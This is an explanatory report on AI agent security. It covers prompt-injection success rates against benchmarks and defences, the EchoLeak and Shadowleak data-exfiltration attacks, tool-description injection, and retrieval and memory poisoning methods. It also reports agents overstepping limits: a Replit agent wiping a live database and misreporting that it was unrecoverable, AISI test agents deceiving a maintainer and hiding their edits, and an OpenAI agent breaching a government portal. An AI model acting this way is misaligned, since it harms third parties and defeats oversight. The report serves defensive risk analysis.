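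Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and a detector cut this to 8%. But the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Success rates varied widely. Against GPT-4o, attacks worked 92% of the time in the messaging service but never for one travel goal that required two unrelated actions.

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to carry them out. Some of the low attack success rates in 2024 therefore reflect limited capability more than resistance to injection. Having the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted text cut the success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as with an agent that pays invoices.

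The benchmark's attacks were general-purpose. In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of what happens when attackers adapt. It used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random part of the office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so the attackers hadn't needed to know the details of the target system.

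CAISI then tried each of five attackers' goals 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80%. If every goal had had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. The goals differed, however, and the right calculation averages over the *m* goals, each with its own chance *p<sub>i</sub>*:

average success after *n* attempts = (1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

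If an attacker has one goal that always succeeds and one that never does, the average success rate stays at 50% however often the attacker tries. A company therefore needs the success rate for the specific attack it is worried about. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately because running a malicious program does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their automated attackers proposed texts, scored the results, kept the most promising and revised them, over and over. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Ten of the defences are meant for prompt injection:

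| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
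| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. The adaptive attackers had large computing budgets, faced one defence at a time and, when attacking a detector, could see its score after each attempt. A thief who emails the accounts-payable desk would see much less. But the human participants beat every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback, so the conditions of the automated tests alone don't explain the result. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

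### EchoLeak

Prompt injection has also defeated the defences of a widely used product. In 2025 the security company Aim found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attack went roughly as follows:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains planted text.
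2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the planted text and puts sensitive data into a web address.
4. The software loads that address automatically, which sends the data to the outsider.

The employee doesn't have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past Microsoft's injection detector and a filter that removed outside links. It also got past a list of approved web domains, because the request went through a Microsoft service on the list. Engineers can fix flaws in a link filter or domain list as they would any other application defect, and blocking the outbound request stops the theft even if the model still follows the planted instructions.

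Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.5. These scores measure severity, so a company shouldn't enter them in its risk register as likelihoods.

The same paper describes Shadowleak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. The attack sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own security monitoring might have recorded nothing. The researchers reported success in all their repeated controlled tests.

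### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards. The figures below for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from the models' system cards, as reported by VentureBeat. Those for Claude Opus 5 come from its card, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security company that runs public contests to attack AI agents and builds benchmarks from the results.

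| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Anthropic: coding agent | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: agent operating a screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: agent operating a screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: agent operating a screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Anthropic: browser agent | 1 | Off | 31.5% |
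| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic: browser agent | 1 | On | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic: browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not specified | Not specified | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI: indirect attacks by its automated attacker | 1 | Not specified | 0.21% |
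| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Comparing single figures from this table could badly mislead a buyer. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, but most eventually succeeded when it operated a screen. The safeguards on Opus 4.8 cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 60, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model should check whether it gets those safeguards.

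The two Gray Swan results at 15 attempts are probably not comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the comparison that Anthropic published and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which suggests that the attacks or the settings differed. Comparing models within one card is safer. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 5.5%, Opus 5 scored 2.0% and the best model from another company, Muse Spark, scored 16.5%.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample with one attempt at each, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

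### Are newer models solving the problem?

The main reason for optimism is how fast the rates have fallen. OpenAI's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark dropped from 27.0% to 8.5% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

OpenAI's training method is also a plausible reason for the improvement. Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, and that in image recognition, only generating new attacks against the model during training produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI now does something similar by training its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns to find their weaknesses. If the lesson from image recognition carries over, these models have learned to resist more than the specific attacks they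 were trained on.

However, OpenAI itself has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, though *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that statement in December 2025, before the latest gains. The recent tests also have limits. OpenAI's internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker that also helps train the model. The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks date from contests held no later than April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had tuned them against the finished model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also looked strong against old attacks until CAISI wrote new ones.

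The best independent evidence comes from a public contest that Gray Swan ran. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, so even one that resisted 99.99% of them would probably have failed at least once. CAISI's other findings seem more useful to a company choosing a model. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare.

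The evidence seems to support each camp on a different question. Newer models stop most casual attacks, and a company has good reason to prefer a model with a low attack success rate. But no published result shows that a model withstands an attacker who can keep adjusting the attack, and sending another email costs almost nothing. A thief could send 15 emails to each of 1,000 companies with similar agents. If the Gray Swan rates applied, about 20 companies would pay the thief at the 2.0% rate and 85 at the 8.5% rate. In practice the results would probably cluster, because agents that share a model tend to fail together.

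These benchmarks also mostly leave out cases like the new bank details, because they count an attack as successful when the agent does something the user never asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar gap in designs that isolate an agent's tools, where a dishonest hotel listing can lead the agent to recommend that hotel while it is still doing the user's task.

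## Tool misuse

Tool misuse is any harmful use of a tool that an agent has permission to call. An agent may misuse a tool because it follows planted text, because it makes a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, or because the misuse helps it complete its task, such as breaking into a website that holds something it needs. Permission to call a tool does not cover everything the agent does with it. A company that gives its agent a web browser has not permitted it to break into other people's websites.

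### What tool misuse leaves out

Suppose $7,840 of the accounts-payable company's money goes to the wrong account. The loss counts as tool misuse only if the payment tool worked properly and the agent ordered the wrong payment. If a thief copied the agent's access key and ordered the payment from his own computer, the cause is a stolen credential, and the company should cancel the key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. If the agent ordered the right payment but a bug in the payment tool sent the money elsewhere, the cause is a defective tool, which an engineer can repair.

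The bank's records might look the same whichever of these happened. The company can often tell them apart by comparing the payment service's records with the agent program's own log. A payment with no matching tool call suggests a stolen key, and a payment that differs from its tool call suggests a defective tool. The comparison works only if the log is reliable, which is one reason to follow the Australian guidance and run agents where they can't write to their logs.

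OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. One example in the Australian guidance is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. This condition can exist without any tool misuse, since an agent might hold the right to delete contracts for years and never delete one. Excessive agency therefore belongs with the causes in a risk register. Removing spare permissions limits the damage from misuse, but an agent can still misuse the tools it needs.

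Published definitions of tool misuse vary. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) counts prompt injection weaknesses as tool misuse and puts confused deputy problems under access control. A vendor's test score for "tool misuse" may therefore cover different failures from those a company lists under that name in its risk register.

### Hijacking, error and overreach

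After an incident, the most useful question is whose goal the harmful action served.

| Cause | Whose goal the action served | Example in accounts payable | Treatment aimed at the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacking | An attacker's | A planted instruction leads the agent to pay a thief | Limit the outside text that can influence a payment |
| Error | Nobody's | The agent reads euros as dollars and pays the wrong amount | Check the inputs and make actions reversible |
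| Overreach | The deployer's or user's | A supplier's website refuses to show a credit note, so the agent logs in with a password it found in an old email | State and enforce limits, and let the agent report that it can't finish |

Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, similarly divide harms by whether they come from misuse, system error or misalignment. One of their examples shows that error and overreach can be hard to tell apart. A user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to improve a productivity measure. The agent misread the request if nothing in the context showed that the appointment mattered, but cancelling it looks more like overreach if the user had said to keep medical appointments.

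The cause of misuse also affects how a company should estimate its likelihood. Errors on routine work tend to occur at a fairly steady rate, which the company can measure. The likelihood of hijacking depends on how many attackers try and how well they adapt. Overreach probably depends on how difficult the task is, so an agent with a clean record on 10,000 simple invoices might overreach on the first one it can't resolve.

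### A hijacked procurement agent

In the Australian guidance's procurement scenario, an attacker uses a compromised minor tool to alter contracts and approve payments. The damage is greater because the organisation gave the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewed those permissions only at deployment, and because other agents had come to rely on its outputs. The attacker needs only carefully worded requests to do things that an ordinary user could not.

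These actions served the attacker's goal. The attacker worked through the agent and did not need to steal its keys, so cancelling the keys would not have removed the cause.

The compromised tool might have looked harmless in a register that rated each tool separately. Its own permissions may have been trivial, but its output went to an agent that could approve payments. A company should therefore rate a tool partly by what the agent that reads its results can do. The scenario is hypothetical, so it does not show how often such attacks happen.

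### An error that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

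Error seems the best description. There was no attacker, and although the agent ignored a rule, which could point to overreach, losing the data did nothing for Lemkin's project. The agent's explanation that it had panicked on seeing empty query results is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent's credentials still allowed it to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With the databases separated, an agent that made the same error would destroy only test data. The agent also made a false statement about restoration, which could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it. Staff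 should test backups without relying on the agent that caused the damage.

### Overreach in the UK AISI runs

The best-documented cases of agents overreaching come from tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet.

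| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed. It had also switched off the providers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. No agent escaped from its test environment, because the agents already had internet access.

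In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents took these actions to complete the task AISI had set, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that no solution existed within the intended scope. Impossible tasks may well push agents to overreach, but this error doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

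Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. A company shouldn't use that figure as a likelihood in its risk register, because few companies ask an agent to hack something with its filters off. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but milder overreach does seem to occur in real use. In a post on misaligned agents, Anthropic (2026) cites a case in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him reverse the decision.

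### The Medicare files

An agent can overreach even when its task doesn't involve hacking. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent asked for certain data, was refused, and then got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the social services agency. It copied non-public health statistics and internal files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the statistics were aggregated and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

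This looks like overreach, because the agent was looking for an answer that its task required. It would be an error if the agent mistook the old portal for a public one, but the earlier refusal makes that less likely. OpenAI said only that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI found the activity on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. It sent the notice to a generic address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. The government's own systems had also missed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to report another improper access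 to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. Faster detection gives an agent less time to do damage, though it doesn't make overreach less likely.

The model was still in training, so the case is weak evidence of how often released products do this. But it gives less reason to assume that this kind of overreach happens only in cyber tests. A company that asks an agent to find a supplier's missing tax number is giving it a similar research task, and some of the places the agent could look are private.

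### Why logs may not reveal the cause

A thorough log contains the agent's context, its tool calls and their results. A tool call doesn't record which text led to it, so investigators can't tell from the log whether a planted instruction caused a payment or the agent would have made it anyway.

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and a program can save that text. An investigator who relies on it to explain a model's actions can reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic did so in July 2026, after its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. In their reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and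 wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

Part of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the history. These copies were much more likely to see the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning during the incident had been biased towards continuing the task.

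Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the incident in a simulation. They restart the agent from a saved point, change one thing in its context and run it many times, because the result of a single replay could be due to chance. If removing a suspicious passage stops the harmful tool call, hijacking is the likely cause. If supplying a missing fact stops it, the agent probably made an error. If the agent still pursues its goal in a harmful way when it has the correct facts and no planted text, the cause is probably overreach.

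Anthropic replayed two incidents that might have looked alike and found that the models responded differently to added evidence. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the replays, it did so much less often when the context contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This is consistent with the model having mistakenly believed it was authorised, though Anthropic also faults it for hardly ever checking. In the second, clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

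Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did the same for the most serious AISI run, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers questioned it separately, it mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A model's correct answer about what is allowed is therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

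The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and the attacks fell to 3 in 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The clear prohibition worked much better than evidence of harm, so it is worth writing one. But written prohibitions can fail, as Lemkin's freeze also did, so a company needs ordinary code to enforce the limits that matter most.

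A model may recognise that a replay is a simulation and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments for that reason. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version involved. If a company can't establish the cause, it should record that in its register and keep treatments for each plausible cause.

### How tool descriptions and results steer an agent

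At each step, the program typically includes in the model's context a list of tools, with each tool's name, a prose description and the details a call requires. The model chooses a tool from that text without inspecting the tool's code. If the accounts-payable agent had two tools for checking bank accounts, and the supplier of the worse one described it as "the official and most reliable check", the agent might well choose that one. The Australian guidance warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

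A tool's description can also contain instructions. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read a private file on the user's computer and put the contents in a spare field of the call. An agent in Cursor, a coding assistant, followed them, while the user saw what looked like a simple addition. Invariant Labs also showed that one tool's description could change how an agent used a different, trusted tool, and that a supplier could alter a description after the user had approved it.

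The file-reading tool in this demonstration worked as intended, but the agent used it for an attacker, so the event was tool misuse by hijacking. If the addition tool had secretly copied the files itself, the agent would instead have made a reasonable call to a malicious tool. Removing the addition tool would end either attack, but blocking the agent's access to private files would help only in the hijacking case. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but gave no general success rate. A company can reduce its exposure by having staff read the full tool descriptions and by checking automatically that nobody has changed them since approval.

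Tool results influence the agent's next choice in the same way. A result might contain a prompt injection, but a false or ambiguous result can mislead the agent even without one. If a contract search fails and returns an empty list, the accounts-payable agent might conclude that the supplier has no agreed price and pay the invoiced amount. Tool developers should therefore distinguish failures from empty results, for example by returning "search failed", to make this error less likely.

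### When every call is allowed

The definition of tool misuse is harder to apply when no single call breaks a rule. Suppose the accounts-payable agent is allowed to read supplier A's contract and to email supplier B. If it emails B a summary of the contract, B learns a rival's prices. The email is the harmful use, so this is still tool misuse, but it's harmful only because of what the agent read earlier.

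Any of the causes could lead to it. Supplier B might have planted an instruction in an invoice, or the agent might have confused two suppliers with similar names. The agent might also have quoted A's lower price to get a discount from B, which would serve the company's goal of saving money.

The Australian guidance criticises organisations that check permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Checking permissions at each call solves that problem, but it does not stop an agent from misusing a tool it is still permitted to use.

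| | Email supplier A | Email supplier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read A's contract | Legitimate | Reveals A's terms |
| Read B's contract | Reveals B's terms | Legitimate |

For legitimate work to continue, a check must allow the agent to read both contracts and email both suppliers. If the check is based only on the tool and the contract or recipient in each call, it will also allow the agent to send either supplier details from the other's contract. Stricter rules of the same kind would block legitimate work too. Scanning the emails would catch a copied clause, but a summary can reveal a price in new words, and no one could prove from the sentence "others charge $26 a pallet" alone where the figure came from.

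The check therefore needs a record of what the agent has read. For example, once the agent opens A's contract, the program could label the session "A" and block emails to anyone outside the company except A. This rule depends only on the record and the recipient, so ordinary code can enforce it however the agent words the email.

Such labels can block ordinary work. An agent that handled all 400 of the day's emails in one session would soon have read several suppliers' contracts and could then not write to any of them. The company could start a new session for each invoice to keep the labels narrow. Sub-agents would have to pass their labels back with their answers. Saved notes would need labels too, or a price the agent noted on Monday could reach a rival supplier on Friday.

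## Retrieval and memory poisoning

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds or alters content in a store that an agent retrieves from, to make the agent's later outputs or actions go wrong. The store may be an index of company documents or the agent's own saved notes. Researchers usually call the attack memory poisoning when it targets the notes.

Suppose the accounts-payable company automatically indexes every attachment its suppliers send. The packaging supplier's signed contract sets the price of a pallet at $28. Somebody at the supplier emails an "amendment" that raises the price to $29, but nobody at the company signs it. When the next invoice for 280 pallets arrives, the agent searches for the agreed price, finds the amendment and pays $8,120 without questioning the price, which is $280 too much. If the supplier bills for 280 pallets every week, the company loses $14,560 a year, and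 every payment stays under the $10,000 approval limit.

### Why it needs its own entry

The amendment contains only a false statement of a kind the agent needs for its work. Because it contains no instruction, it differs from prompt injection, and most injection defences have very little to detect. Ghosh and colleagues also list memory poisoning separately from prompt injection. In their table, prompt injection leads to an unintended tool action, while memory poisoning leads to unsafe decisions based on a false history.

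The two can overlap, because an attacker can plant an instruction in an index as easily as a false price. The register entry for the store should therefore cover both and list which of them each control stops.

Training-data poisoning differs from retrieval poisoning because it changes the model's parameters. The attacker gets material into the text a provider trains on, and deleting every copy of the original document afterwards doesn't remove its effect on the model. Retrieval poisoning doesn't change the parameters, so if the company deletes the amendment, the next search returns the true price, unless the agent has already copied the false one into its notes.

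A genuine but outdated document can cause the same overpayment. If the $29 price came from a contract that expired in 2021, the company needs a better way to retire old contracts. If somebody planted it, the company also needs to find out who did so and what else they added. The company can list both in the register as causes of one event, payment at the wrong price.

### The two conditions

A planted text has to do two things, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It must rank among the top *k* results for the target question, where *k* is the number of passages the program adds to the context. Once there, it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. The chance that the attack works is therefore

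P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

The conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no false answer, while a convincing false answer might rank too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues satisfy both conditions by joining the target question to a short false passage written by a language model.

With the two-number vectors used earlier, suppose the agent's question about the pallet price is at (0.8, 0.6) and the program retrieves the top two passages.

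| Text in the index | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price clause in the signed contract | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| False clause with the question in front | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.95 |
| Letter confirming the $28 price | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| False clause alone | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

On its own, the false clause ranks too low to be retrieved. With the question placed in front of it, the clause ranks second and displaces the letter, which would have supported the true price. The model now receives one true clause and one false one, so the outcome depends on the second condition.

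### The first strong result

Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question and had the program retrieve five. In the main version of the attack, the attacker could not read the store, query the model or examine the search software. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack produced the chosen false answer to 97% of questions with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, 99% with a store of 5,233,329 passages and 91% with one of 8,841,823. A large store gives little protection, because a planted passage competes only with the few others on the same subject.

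Comparisons with simpler attacks support the two-condition account. In the smallest store, planting only the question succeeded 3% of the time, although the search nearly always found it, while planting only the false passage succeeded 69% of the time. But in the second store, the false passage alone worked every time, so an attacker doesn't always need to copy the question.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. When the attacker planted five passages and the program retrieved five, about 96% of what the model read from the smallest store was false. The success rate fell when the program retrieved more than five passages. It was also lower, between 52% and 72%, against an agent that searched in several steps.

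### Realistic collections of documents

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, then added more passages containing the correct answer. They tested other attacks the same way, including CorruptRAG, which *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced as a method that needs only one planted text per question.

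| Attack | Original store | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, tuned to the search software | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, stronger variant | 88% | 50% | 20% |

For most questions, the original store returned only one correct passage. The larger stores returned several, which displaced some of the planted texts and gave the model more evidence against the rest.

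This is reassuring for questions that many documents answer. A contract index is often closer to the original store, because a single clause may be the only text that sets the price of a pallet, so the company should not assume the low rates apply to it.

Real systems also process documents before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) points out that splitting a document into passages can break up a planted text, and reports that slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. But the attack it presents is built to survive such processing. A one-sentence price clause would probably survive splitting too.

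### Stronger models

Better models are still vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models. Attack success ranged from 7 scenarios (46.7%) on GPT-5.3 to 14 (93.3%) on Llama 4. The gap is large, but the exact rates are uncertain because there were only 15 scenarios.

The most effective attack also depends on the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared attacks that use a single planted document. A direct instruction worked best on GPT-5.2, succeeding 91% to 99% of the time, while CorruptRAG's false statement presented as an update worked best on GPT-5.5. The newer model may be less likely to follow instructions in documents while still relying on their factual claims, but two models are too few to establish this.

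In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and Chen (2026) split a false claim across several documents. No document contains the whole claim, so a person who checked each one separately might find nothing wrong, but a model that reads them together infers the false conclusion. The paper reports success rates above 80% and argues that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable to this attack.

Most of these benchmarks use questions about public facts. A model trained on text that names the head of a well-known company has some basis for rejecting a passage that names somebody else. The pallet price would not be in its training data, so the published rates may understate the risk for a company's private documents.

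### Why good filter results can mislead

Many proposed defences try to detect and filter out poisoned passages after retrieval, and some look very good in tests. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a filter-based defence called TrustRAG cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 5%.

PoisonedRAG's software puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a filter can learn to detect this pattern instead of the falsehood. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's original passages, the search still found 93% of them, but the share missed by RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt, rose from 19% to 76%.

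TrustRAG's filtering stage had a similar problem with length. It caught all the planted medical passages at first, but missed 83% of them after Kumar and Sahaym padded them with shuffled words to the length of genuine ones.

They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the setting they recommended. A company that buys such a filter should ask for its miss rate on planted passages that don't contain the question, and for the share of genuine documents it discards.

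### From one session to the next

In memory poisoning, the agent must save the planted content before the two conditions can be met. The attacker can then be absent when the harm occurs. A supplier's email might lead the agent to save a note that this supplier's invoices need no price check. A month later, the program loads the note as part of the agent's own records, and its wording doesn't show that it came from the supplier.

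Researchers have gradually shown that an attacker needs less access than they first assumed.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentPoison (2024) | To write entries directly into the memory, know its contents and examine the search model; a trigger phrase must appear in a later request | Access to the language model |
| MINJA (2025) | To send the agent requests as an ordinary user | Direct access to the memory |
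| Sleeper memory poisoning (2026) | To control a document or web page that the user gives the agent | Any access to the memory, the model or the later session |

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) recounts how AgentPoison showed that a planted memory can take over an agent's actions. Few outsiders could meet the attack's requirements, so the threat comes mainly from insiders or people who have already broken in. MINJA gets the agent to carry out a harmful plan and save it as an example for later. This endangers other users only if the agent keeps one memory for them and the attacker, as a customer-service agent that learns from all its conversations might.

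The third attack is the most relevant to an agent that reads outside email. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make assistants save a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories meant to affect later actions, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. In tests where a separate program managed the memory, the full attack, from saving a false memory to retrieving and using it, changed later conversations 41% to 74% of the time.

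Those documents contained instructions to save something. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also tested false statements that contained no instructions but looked worth remembering. The agent OpenClaw saved 8% of them, and the agent HERMES saved 65%. Both used the same language model, so the difference came from the design of the agent around the model. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it calls a tool to do so.

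Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tracked a single planted instruction through long series of tasks, using five memory systems. With A-MEM, the planted material reached the agent's context in 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, or 21% of all later tasks. With Graphiti, the agent acted on the material just as often once it was retrieved, but it was retrieved in only 33% of tasks, so the overall rate was 8%. Refining the planted text for each memory system raised the highest overall rate to 46%.

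The rates fell to between 0% and 5% when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, because the planted text had more competition. Even so, with the worst-affected system, the attack succeeded in at least one task in 45% of the series.

Memory poisoning also affects commercial products. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described how lasting recommendations are planted in an assistant's memory for profit, which they call AI recommendation poisoning. Dash and colleagues count it among real-world incidents, alongside 2025 disclosures involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. A planted preference for one packaging supplier could go unnoticed for a long time, because the agent might have had good reasons to recommend that supplier anyway.

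### Which controls stop a false statement

Controls that look for commands work much less well on false statements than controls on where content comes from.

| Control | Effect on a planted instruction | Effect on a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection detector | Caught 29–84% in tests by Dash and colleagues | Caught 11–47% |
| Training the model to rank its sources | Often stops it | Little effect unless the statement conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction |
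| Write permissions on the store | Stops anyone without permission | The same |
| Provenance record, used to filter results | Stops text from excluded sources | The same |
| Retrieval limited to the user's own rights | Stops text in documents the user can't open | The same |
| Agreement across independent sources | May stop an instruction found in only one source | Stops it if enough sources are honest |
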